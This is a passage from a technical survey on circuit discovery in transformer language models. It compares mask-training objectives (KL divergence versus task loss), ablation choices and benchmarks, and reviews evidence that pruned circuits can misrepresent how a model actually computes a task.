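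Conmy and colleagues' results on two tiny models compiled from programs support this explanation. The known circuits of these models are correct under zero ablation, and there the advantage reversed in favour of zeros. When the mask minimised the model's error on the task, switching from activations from other inputs to zeros raised its score from 0.525 to 0.829 on one model and from 0.193 to 0.801 on the other. The large effect of the replacement in the table may therefore depend more on whether the search and the reference used the same kind than on which kind is better.

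The same bias should favour the task metrics, since the original researchers also used them. KL divergence still did better on IOI, which makes its advantage there more convincing, although we can't tell from the scores which edges account for it.

The reference circuits also involve much guesswork. To turn the IOI circuit into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which gave 1,041 edges. The Greater-Than circuit would have more than doubled in size if they had included every early connection its discoverers described, so they added only the connections from early MLPs. They warn that hand-traced circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

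The docstring reference is the weakest of the three. The researchers who found the circuit had suggested which edges mattered but had no software for testing them. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37-edge circuit, its mean logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gave a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. Its KL divergence from the model was 1.1. A 258-edge circuit found by ACDC had a logit difference of 0.58 and a divergence of 0.33. A mask that scores 0.94 on docstrings has therefore closely recovered a circuit that can't do the task by itself.

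*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports agreement with a reference separately from agreement with the model's behaviour because the two measurements don't always lead to the same conclusion.

The IOI reference circuit includes the two negative heads. ACDC found these heads only with KL divergence and a very low threshold, so the circuits it found with other settings score lower against the reference. Conmy and colleagues report that searches also miss negative components in the docstring circuit. They see this as a limitation of every method that optimises a single metric.

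### Scrambling the model

Conmy and colleagues also ran tests that didn't need a reference circuit. On the induction task, they measured how far each circuit's predictions were from the full model's. They drew the examples from 40 passages of ordinary web text, each 300 tokens long, and looked only at tokens the model could predict by induction.

Here all three search methods generally found circuits with lower loss when they replaced activations with zeros rather than with activations from other prompts. Conmy and colleagues were surprised, since zeros should be more destructive, and suggested that zeros might especially disrupt components that hurt performance. Li and Janson's idea of spoofing offers another explanation, which is that activations from a different passage can insert misleading information about the next token.

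Like Cao and colleagues, they checked whether a search could succeed on a model that had never learned the task, using a "reset" copy of each model. They made each copy by shuffling the values in every layer's query, key and value matrices and in the biases of any MLPs. This disrupts what the components do but largely preserves features such as the average size of the activations.

They then searched for circuits in the reset model but scored them against the outputs of the original trained model. This target was necessary because a mask with every switch on has a KL divergence of zero from the reset model's own outputs, so scoring against those outputs would not have tested whether the search could invent a behaviour.

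All the methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained model than on the reset one, so they were detecting something the model had learned. But the mask trained with zeros and a method that ranks components by their gradients also reduced the loss on the reset model, and the mask trained with altered activations did so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

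Part of the improvement may come from the embeddings and the final conversion to logits, which the shuffling didn't change and which alone can predict some common pairs of tokens. Setting the scrambled heads to zero removes their noise and leaves those predictions intact, whereas using activations from another prompt can't remove the noise, because the scrambled heads still add their output for that prompt. This would explain why the loss was easier to reduce with zeros, even though there was no induction mechanism to find.

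Even so, the test shows that a matching objective doesn't guarantee that the mask uncovers an existing mechanism. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue against replacing with zeros or averages, because pruning might then learn a new solution instead of finding the one the model normally uses. They prefer altered prompts because these push the model towards a different answer, so the circuit has to include the parts that distinguish the two answers.

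### Mixing the two targets

More recent methods often train one mask on both targets. Zheng and colleagues varied the balance by giving KL divergence a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and cross-entropy on the correct answer the remaining weight. They tested the resulting circuits on IOI in GPT-2, measuring how much accuracy the model lost without each circuit and how much of the hand-traced circuit the mask recovered.

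A mixture with a weight of 0.75 on KL divergence did best on both measures, and KL divergence alone did much worse. This experiment is the closest recent counterpart to Conmy and colleagues' comparison, and it uses cross-entropy. But the accuracy measure favours the task target. Removing a part that helps the model lowers its accuracy, while removing a negative head can raise it, so a circuit that correctly includes negative heads may get a worse score.

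Zheng and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that some important components contribute to the right answer without changing the logits much. That can't be the whole explanation, since cross-entropy also depends only on the logits. The two losses do, however, respond differently to small changes. Suppose that the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and that one part raises its logit by 0.1. Removing the part from the full model changes the two losses as follows:

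$$\Delta L_{\text{task}} \approx (1-0.70)\times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70)(0.30)(0.1)^2 = 0.031,$$

$$\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70)(0.30)(0.1)^2 = 0.001.$$

Removing this part raises task loss about 30 times as much as it raises KL divergence. Near the full model, the increase in task loss is proportional to the part's effect, whereas the increase in KL divergence grows with the square of the effect. If each open switch adds 0.01 to the loss, the task objective keeps this part and the matching objective drops it. A mask trained only on KL divergence may therefore lose many parts that each help a little. The same calculation applies to parts that hurt a little, which could be another reason KL-based searches miss negative components unless the threshold is very low. The gap narrows as the circuit moves away from the full model, because removing further parts then raises KL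 divergence more.

No single balance between matching the model and solving the task worked best everywhere. For their main experiments on GPT-2, Zheng and colleagues gave KL divergence a weight of 0.75 on IOI and 0.25 on completing acronyms. They swapped these weights for Llama 3.2 1B and used 0.75 on both tasks for Qwen 3 1.7B. They also changed other training settings between these runs, and their method alternates between finding important parts and classifying what those parts do, so the weights don't show that one model or task inherently needs more matching than another.

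Haider and colleagues add KL divergence to a margin loss,

$$L_{\text{task}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell_y - \ell_w)\big),$$

where $\ell_y$ and $\ell_w$ are the logits of the right and wrong candidates and $m$ is a chosen margin. Unlike simply maximising the logit difference, this loss stops rewarding the mask once the difference reaches $m$. They didn't train versions with only one of the two losses, but they did compare their circuits in GPT-2 with circuits from other methods. One of these, DiscoGP, masks both edges and individual weights and uses zeros as the replacement.

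| Method | IOI: accuracy | IOI: KL divergence | IOI: logit difference | Pronouns: KL divergence | Pronouns: logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning (KL target, altered prompts) | 95.2% | 0.169 | 3.618 | 0.070 | 3.983 |
| Haider and colleagues (both targets, altered prompts) | 95.8% | 0.466 | 5.012 | 0.337 | 4.735 |
| DiscoGP (zeros) | 93.1% | 6.687 | 8.750 | 5.090 | 5.375 |

On IOI, the three methods had nearly the same accuracy, but the largest KL divergence was about 40 times the smallest. The first two rows fit the expectation that adding a task loss increases the logit difference and worsens the match to the model. But the methods also differ in what they remove. For instance, Edge Pruning kept every MLP, while Haider and colleagues' method removed half of them on IOI. Haider and colleagues also caution that DiscoGP's use of zeros limits the comparison. On Greater-Than,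 the match was about as close with both targets as with KL divergence alone (0.048 against 0.044), so adding a task loss doesn't always make the match noticeably worse.

### Training without a target

*IBCircuit* tested a more extreme change by removing the output target. The method replaces part of each component's activation with random noise that has the same mean and variance as that component's activations in the current batch of prompts.

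The experiment compared masks trained with the KL divergence term, the information penalty, or both, and scored them on how well they found the heads in the hand-traced IOI circuit. The mask trained with only the KL term did slightly worse than the one trained with both, and the mask trained with only the penalty did far worse.

This result doesn't compare KL divergence with a task loss, though people sometimes cite results like it in favour of KL divergence. The penalty depends on the switches and the activations, not on the model's predictions, so training a mask on the penalty alone can't identify which parts matter for the output. Cross-entropy on the right name might have provided that information just as well as KL divergence did.

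A second comparison, on Greater-Than, kept the KL target and changed only the size penalty, replacing the information penalty with the one from subnetwork probing. The resulting circuits were about as good when they had fewer than 20 components, but larger ones were significantly worse both at the task and at matching the model.

### Two scores for evaluation

The *MIB* benchmark scores circuits separately for solving the task and for matching the model. Mueller and colleagues build both scores from the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers,

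$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

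CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards a large logit difference, even one larger than the full model's. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises departures from the full model in either direction. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the areas from those points. Covering many sizes keeps the result from depending on one choice of $\lambda$ or one threshold.

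CPR and CMD can easily rank two methods in opposite orders. If one method's circuits recover 130% of the logit difference at every size and another's recover 90%, the first has the better CPR (1.3 against 0.9) and the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.3).

Mueller and colleagues found a similar result when they tested Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. They trained a mask with Li and Janson's method, using KL divergence as the objective and activations from altered prompts as the replacement. This mask had the best CPR of all the methods, 1.17, but a CMD of 0.20. A gradient-based method that estimates each edge's effect at several points between the normal and altered activations had a CPR of only 0.77 but the best CMD, 0.05.

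The two scores for the gradient-based method must come from different circuits. For a single set of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1, which here would be 0.23. Mueller and colleagues build the circuits differently for each score. For CPR, they choose the edges with the highest scores, which favours edges that help the model answer correctly. For CMD, they choose the edges with the largest absolute scores, so the circuits can also include edges that strongly hurt performance. The reversal is therefore a difference between two methods, each adapted to its own score, and not between two fixed circuits.

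The trained mask gives each edge a probability, which is never negative, so both procedures choose the same circuits, and its scores can be combined to show how those circuits departed from the model. If $a$ is the area between $f$ and 1 where $f$ is above 1, and $b$ is the area between them where $f$ is below 1, then $a - b = 0.17$ and $a + b = 0.20$, so $a$ is about 0.185 and $b$ about 0.015. Nearly all the error came from circuits that favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did, even though the mask had been trained to match the model.

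One likely reason is that Mueller and colleagues trained the mask with a single size penalty and then used its probabilities to build circuits of all ten sizes. Training directly optimised the match at only one level of sparsity. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, while CMD uses only a logit difference. The training set also had just 110 questions.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 10,000 training prompts available, the same mask-training method matched the model much more closely, with a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. A related gradient-based method had the same CMD but a CPR of 1.85. Mueller and colleagues weren't surprised that the mask was less competitive on CPR, since they had trained it to match the model.

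## Task-trained masks that find circuits the model does not use

A mask trained to produce correct answers can put together a circuit that the full model doesn't use. The loss rewards any circuit that answers correctly, and no term in it depends on what the full model computes. Each part the mask can switch off doubles the number of possible circuits. With enough circuits, some may give the right answers by accident, and gradient descent may find them.

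### Solutions that exist by accident

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give a simple version of this argument. Suppose a network has random weights, and let $q$ be the probability that any given subnetwork happens to do a task well. If the network has $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none of them does the task well is about

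$$(1-q)^S.$$

This approaches zero as $S$ grows, however small $q$ is. Forty switches give about 1.1 trillion subnetworks, so if $q$ is one in a billion, about 1,100 of them should work. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent even though they share weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues offer it only as an intuition about very wide networks.

Searching only for small circuits reduces the number of candidates, but a great many remain. A two-layer transformer of width 1,024 has 8,192 points where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream, and each is a node in the pruning procedure of Gao and colleagues. There are about $4 \times 10^{32}$ ways to choose 10 of these nodes and $9 \times 10^{84}$ ways to choose 30. We can't tell from these counts whether accidental solutions exist, because nobody knows $q$.

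### Masks on untrained networks

Task-trained masks do find circuits the model does not use when the network's weights are random. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask, using the correct labels. Without a mask, or with a random one, such a network is right about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

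| Network | Random weights, trained mask | The same, with constants and rescaling | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

For the middle column, Zhou and colleagues replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign. They also multiplied the surviving weights in each layer by the ratio of total weights to surviving weights. In the six-layer network, rescaling alone raised accuracy from 65.3% to 76.3%, which was most of the improvement.

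They describe masking as a kind of training. Ordinary training can raise or lower each weight, while a mask can only set it to zero, but with hundreds of thousands of weights, that is enough to learn the task.

Ramanujan and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They trained a score for every weight and kept the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each layer. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, this subnetwork reached 67.95% accuracy. It reached 73.3% when the random weights within a layer had the same magnitude and differed only in sign. A normally trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the subnetwork, also reaches 73.3%.

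Two of their other results suggest that accuracy depends on how many subsets of weights the search can choose from. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible subsets is largest at 50%. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network but kept the same number of weights in the mask, so the gain came from having more weights to choose from.

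The effect also occurs in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained masks for machine translation and measured BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. With random weights throughout, the masked networks scored 29.45 on one standard dataset and 17.29 on another. With pretrained word embeddings, they scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what trained transformers achieved.

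These results differ from the lottery ticket hypothesis of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, although people sometimes confuse the two. Frankle and Carbin train a network, set its smallest weights to zero, return the others to their starting values and train those again. A "winning ticket" is a subnetwork that learns well. The masked networks above do the task with weights that were never trained, which is more worrying for anyone using masks to discover what a model has learned.

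Still, these masks had far more freedom than circuit masks usually do, since they were selected from hundreds of thousands or millions of weights and often kept a large share of them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained masks that kept 5% of the weights in small digit-recognition networks, and found that the masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. A task-trained mask's performance therefore depends partly on what the model has learned, but training the mask can also contribute to it.

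### Replicating the weight-sparse circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, Jacob Drori asks whether this happens with small circuits in trained language models. Drori replicated the work of Gao and colleagues with four two-layer transformers, each trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories.

| Width | Share of weights that are non-zero | Number of non-zero weights |
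|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

In the pronoun task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In a simplified version of IOI, it completes sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", according to the gender of the first name. In the question task, it ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, as in "why do you want that key?" and "that is why I want the key." The IOI and question tasks used the two-token version of the cross-entropy loss.

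The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori changed the pruning procedure to replace missing activations with zeros instead of averages. Zeros gave much smaller circuits in all but one of the comparisons. On the pronoun task, a circuit needed about 10 nodes with zeros but about 100 with averages. A commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite, so the advantage of zeros may depend on the model or the tasks.

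The circuits also looked easy to understand. In the IOI circuit, one attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. It reads from nodes that respond to male or female names and writes to a node that is positive when the first name is female. That node lowers the logit of "him". Drori based this description on activations in the pruned model, but for several of the circuits, the original model worked differently.

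### A task the model does not do

The most direct test used a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the circuit had to complete "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and "when rita went to the woods," with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, meaning the circuit typically gave the nonsensical answer a probability above 95%.

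The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori calls "somewhat reassuring". The difference is larger than it sounds, because in a model of width 1,024, picking out 10 of the 8,192 nodes counted above takes about 108 bits of information, while picking out 30 takes about 282. The mask therefore had to contribute much less to the real solution, presumably because the model had already learned more of it in training.

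One commenter pointed out that a big enough heap of random metal scraps will contain something that works as a screw, but that the shape of a screw is still evidence of what it is for. A circuit much smaller than any that pruning can find for a nonsensical task is likewise evidence about the model. But a researcher who finds a 30-node circuit for a real task can't tell whether that is unusually small without also trying a nonsensical one.

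The nonsense circuit could also reuse the distinction between male and female names that the model already makes to choose pronouns. The mask only had to find nodes that would turn this distinction into a preference between "is" and "when". So the test shows that pruning can attach a real feature to an output the model doesn't connect it with, but not that 30 nodes are enough to build any computation.

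### The same nodes doing different work

A circuit for a real task can also misrepresent how the model does the task. One of the pronoun circuits used attention nodes from only one head, head 7 in layer 1. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token because the mask removed all its query and key nodes, which determine where a head attends.

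The circuit works anyway because of the values, which determine what information a head copies. A head's output is

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention to token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value. The mask kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other tokens. With seven tokens and equal attention, the output is about $v_{\text{name}}/7$, which is weak but still shows the gender of the name. The original model finds the name by attending to it, and the circuit leaves this step out entirely.

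Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning, and found three whose behaviour had changed.

| Circuit | Node's behaviour in the circuit | Node's behaviour in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name and lowers the logit of "him" when it is female | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
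| Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

The change in the first row may be fairly harmless. If the node stays near zero for names of the other gender in both cases, it is always higher for male names than for female names, and pruning has only shifted its values by a constant. The other two changes are more serious. In the full model, those nodes don't carry the information they supply in the circuit, so they can't have the same function in both.

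A node can change in this way when several inputs cancel. Suppose one part of the model adds $g$ to a node, where $g$ is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, while another part adds $-g$. In the full model, the node carries no information about gender. If the mask removes the second part, the node carries $g$ and distinguishes the two genders perfectly. A commenter who had seen similar results when pruning other models suspected this kind of cancellation and suggested testing circuits with random or adversarial ablations, so that a mask can't succeed by depending on one particular combination of missing parts.

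### A circuit that learns the wrong rule

If a circuit and the model use different rules, they should disagree on some prompts. Drori trained the IOI masks only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On all of these, a circuit could get the right answer either by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. When both names have the same gender, only matching the first name works.

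The model of width 3,072 gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". It must therefore rely mainly on the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing the mask's random starting values and the order of the training data. The loss fell below 0.15 in 77 runs. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the wrong rule.

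The cut-off may have been part of the problem. The model's average probability of 0.89 implies an average cross-entropy of at least $-\ln 0.89 = 0.117$, and more if the probability varies between prompts. To meet the cut-off of 0.15, a small circuit therefore has to come close to the model's own loss, or even go below it.

The wrong rule may also have some basis in the model. Suppose that each rule adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the correct pronoun when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong. Let $a$ be the amount for the first rule and $b$ the amount for the second. Then

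$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.89}{0.11} = 2.09, \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{0.81}{0.19} = 1.45,$$

which gives $a = 1.77$ and $b = 0.32$. This is only a rough calculation from two averages, but on these assumptions the model gets about 15% of its preference on opposite-gender prompts from the second name. Pruning could have picked out this minor influence and made it the whole solution. The circuit would then consist of something real, but it would still give the wrong account of how the model chooses a pronoun.

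Repeated runs normally produce slightly different masks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained similar masks on a vision transformer with 74,160 nodes, and two identical runs differed in about 3% of their decisions. The differences between Drori's runs mattered more because circuits with acceptable losses could give opposite answers to new prompts. A researcher who had run the pruning only once could not have told from the loss which rule the circuit followed.

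### How layer normalisation amplifies a weak signal

A circuit with 10 nodes should produce a much weaker signal than a model with thousands. One reason it can still give confident answers is layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size before the next part of the model reads it. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the model divides the residual stream $h$, with $d$ dimensions, by its root mean square:

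$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}} .$$

The last of these steps comes just before the model converts the residual stream into logits. Drori explains how a small circuit can exploit this step.

1. In the full model, many nodes each write a small amount in the direction that raises the correct logit. Other nodes write in other directions, which makes the whole vector longer.
2. The mask keeps a few of the helpful nodes and removes nearly everything else. The signal shrinks, but the vector as a whole shrinks more.
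3. The final normalisation divides by this smaller length, so it amplifies whatever is left.
4. The correct logit can end up as high as before, or higher, although most of the nodes that raised it in the full model are gone.

Suppose 40 nodes each contribute 0.1 to the correct direction, for a total of 4, and the whole vector has length 20. A circuit keeps 5 of these nodes, and its vector has length 1.

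| | Signal before normalisation | Length used for division | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Circuit with the full model's scale | 0.5 | 20 | 0.025 |

The circuit's signal is one-eighth the size of the original before normalisation but larger than the original afterwards. Rescaling the surviving weights had a similar benefit in the random networks of Zhou and colleagues. The amplification from normalisation could also help explain why replacing activations with zeros gave such small circuits. Average activations would keep some of the vector's original length, so normalisation would amplify the signal less.

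To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the number that each normalisation step divided by, and used the same numbers in the masked model. The last row of the table shows that, as expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss with this "freezing".

Freezing the scales had a mixed effect on the wrong-rule problem. The circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model of width 3,072 but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model of width 1,024. All 100 runs for a given model and task shared training settings chosen by an automated search, so one lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all of them. Amplification is a good explanation for the small size of the circuits, but preventing it doesn't reliably make them follow the model's rule.

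### What the replication can show about the objective

These results show that a task loss combined with zero ablation can produce misleading circuits, but they don't isolate the task loss as the cause. Drori didn't use KL divergence to train masks to match the model, and compared zero ablation with mean ablation only by circuit size, not by faithfulness.

The case against the task loss is clearest for the nonsense task. A matching objective would reward predicting "is" after "when leo went to the woods," only if the model already predicted it. But the value used to replace pruned components may also matter, since every nonsense circuit came from pruning with zeros. When Conmy and colleagues searched for induction in scrambled models, zeros made it easier to reduce the loss even though the target was a trained model's output.

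The choice between zeros and averages matters less for the uniform attention, because fixing every query and key at its average also gives all tokens the same attention score. Averages might still have made it harder for the circuit to work without the attention pattern, by limiting how much its weak signal was amplified.

The wrong rule results largely from the choice of training prompts. On opposite-gender prompts, both rules choose the pronoun that the model usually prefers, so a matching objective could distinguish them only through small differences in probability. Adding same-gender prompts would penalise the wrong rule under either objective.

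Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't judge a method only by how small a circuit it finds at a given loss. The project adopted zeros because they improved that trade-off, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Drori also expects attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an output, to be more faithful because researchers prune them without directly optimising the loss. This prediction implies that the objective is partly to blame, but the replication didn't test it.

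### Evidence from the unpruned model

Gao and colleagues defend averages by arguing that unusual states should usually hurt a model's performance, which is plausible for a mask chosen at random. But training compares a vast number of masks and keeps those with low loss, so it can find the rare combinations of missing parts that help. The nonsense circuit is an example, although Drori found it using zeros rather than averages.

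Gao and colleagues also deleted the few nodes in each circuit from the full model. This severely damaged the model's performance on the task, slightly more so for larger circuits. Their circuits are therefore unlikely to be made entirely of parts the model doesn't need. Like any removal test, though, this doesn't show that the parts play the same role in the full model as in the circuit.

For the reverse check, Drori removed nodes from the full model one at a time, ranked them by how much the task loss rose, and counted how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. Drori doesn't consider this decisive, because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. They may just keep the activations in their normal range, much as a constant would.

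Gao and colleagues ran more specific checks on the full model for the circuits they studied by hand. Their circuit for closing strings treats one attention query as a constant. When they fixed that query at a constant value over the whole pretraining distribution, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant was therefore a reasonable simplification of what the model does. A similar check on the pronoun circuit would be to make the head attend uniformly, leave the rest of the model intact, and test whether the model still predicts the right pronoun.

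Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took a different approach to the same kinds of model. They removed one MLP weight at a time and left everything else running, which gives the remaining parts little opportunity to take on new roles. A language model then wrote a short program to predict where in a text the weight mattered. To test the program, they restored the weight only at the predicted positions and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

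$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where each $L$ is the model's cross-entropy in that condition. A description passed if restoring the weight where it applied repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the positions, so that "everywhere" couldn't count as an answer.

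When descriptions had to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text, 15.0% of the non-zero weights tested in a model from Gao and colleagues passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. The rates for the dense models were 1.5% in Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Weight-sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, although most of them still failed the test. This is compatible with the replication, since Drori was criticising the pruning and not the sparse models.

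## Why matching the model's outputs does not prove use

A matching objective penalises a circuit for doing a task the model doesn't do, but it still judges the circuit only by its outputs. To get from a low KL divergence to the claim that the model uses the circuit, a researcher needs four more premises:

1. The parts outside the circuit contribute nothing, as opposed to cancelling one another out.
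2. The model has no second path that produces the same output.
3. A different mechanism would have given different outputs on the tested prompts.
4. Each part of the circuit does the same job when the rest of the model is running.

Any of these can be false when the divergence is exactly zero.

### Parts that cancel

Suppose three parts of a model add +2, +3 and −3 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The total is 2, which gives the right name a probability of 0.88 if we count only these two names. A mask that keeps only the first part also produces a difference of 2, so its KL divergence from the full model is zero. The size penalty then favours this mask over one that keeps all three parts.

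The difference is 2 in the full model. Removing only the first part, the one part in the circuit, lowers it to 0. Removing only the second lowers it to −1, so the model prefers the wrong name, and removing only the third raises it to 5. Each part the mask left out therefore has a larger effect on its own than the part it kept.

The circuit correctly includes the first part, which the model uses, but wrongly omits the other two. On prompts where the third part contributes −1 instead of −3, the second and third parts no longer cancel, so the model's difference is 4 while the circuit's is still 2.

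The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. If the third part contributes −2.8, the full model's difference is 2.2. Dropping the second and third parts together gives a KL divergence of 0.002. Dropping just the third gives 0.18, and dropping just the second gives 0.77. Almost any useful size penalty would remove the pair.

Removing parts one at a time can miss a part's contribution in a real model, because the parts affect each other. In GPT-2 small, for example, negative heads suppress names that earlier heads have promoted. Suppose the first part adds 2 to the logit difference, the second adds 3, and the third subtracts 3 by suppressing what the second writes. Removing the second part leaves the third with nothing to suppress, so the difference stays at 2. The second part then looks irrelevant, although removing the third raises the difference to 5.

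### Paths that duplicate each other

In the hypothetical OR model that Wang and colleagues described, either of two paths is enough to produce the behaviour. If the KL divergence is $D$ when both paths are removed, and each path kept adds $\lambda$ to the loss, then the loss is $2\lambda$ with both paths, $\lambda$ with one, and $D$ with neither. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and $D$, the mask with the lowest loss keeps exactly one path.

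When several circuits match the model's outputs equally well, the loss doesn't determine which one the method finds. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the choice to the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning and to the search order in ACDC. Conmy and colleagues had already noticed one case where the search order changed ACDC's results.

Which prompt an experiment starts from determines whether it can detect the second path. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares noising, which is another name for counterfactual ablation, with denoising, in which the researcher runs the altered prompt and restores one component's normal activation. Suppose component C depends on components A and B, and the researcher changes only A.

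| | Normal prompt, A replaced | Altered prompt, A restored |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | C stops working, so A looks important | C still doesn't work, so A looks unimportant |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | C still works, so A looks unimportant | C works again, so A looks important |

Replacing a part tests whether the behaviour needs it, and restoring a part tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. Neither result implies the other. Mask training usually relies on the first test, since it looks for parts it can replace without changing the output. It therefore keeps both inputs of an AND gate but needs to keep only one input of an OR gate.

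Restoring parts one at a time can also miss parts that the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's normal activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who restored only single parts would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

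Chen and colleagues looked for OR gates in GPT-2 small on IOI by searching for circuits with both procedures. They classified an edge as an input to an OR gate if it appeared only when they restored activations. Removing one such edge barely changed the KL divergence. In the circuits they examined, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from components to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, as one would expect of spare copies.

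Two findings suggest that redundancy is a less serious problem than it would be with a perfect OR gate. Edges that appeared in both searches, which Chen and colleagues interpret as adding separate contributions, affected the output much more than edges from AND or OR gates. Real backups also tend to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components make up for about 70% of a lost effect. If the main head adds 1 to a logit and its backup adds only 0.7 in its absence, a circuit that keeps the backup instead of the main head falls short by 0.3, so the matching loss is lower for the circuit with the main head. This difference disappears if an error elsewhere in the circuit makes up the shortfall.

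### Prompts that don't separate the mechanisms

On a task with two possible answers, each prompt supplies only one number to match. If all the prompts also follow one template, very different mechanisms can give the same numbers.

One IOI template that Bhaskar and colleagues used produces prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". If every prompt has this order, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit that copies the first name gives the same outputs as one that picks the name that isn't repeated. They disagree only when the first two names are swapped to "Friends Kristi and Juana", where the first circuit outputs "Kristi" and the second outputs "Juana".

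In GPT-2 small, a group of heads in layers 7 and 8 signals whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Movers use this signal to attend to the other name rather than simply copying the first name. If every prompt has the names in the same order, the signal never changes. If the altered prompts use new names but keep the repetition in the same place, the replacement activations already contain the right signal, so a mask can drop the heads that compute it without raising the KL divergence.

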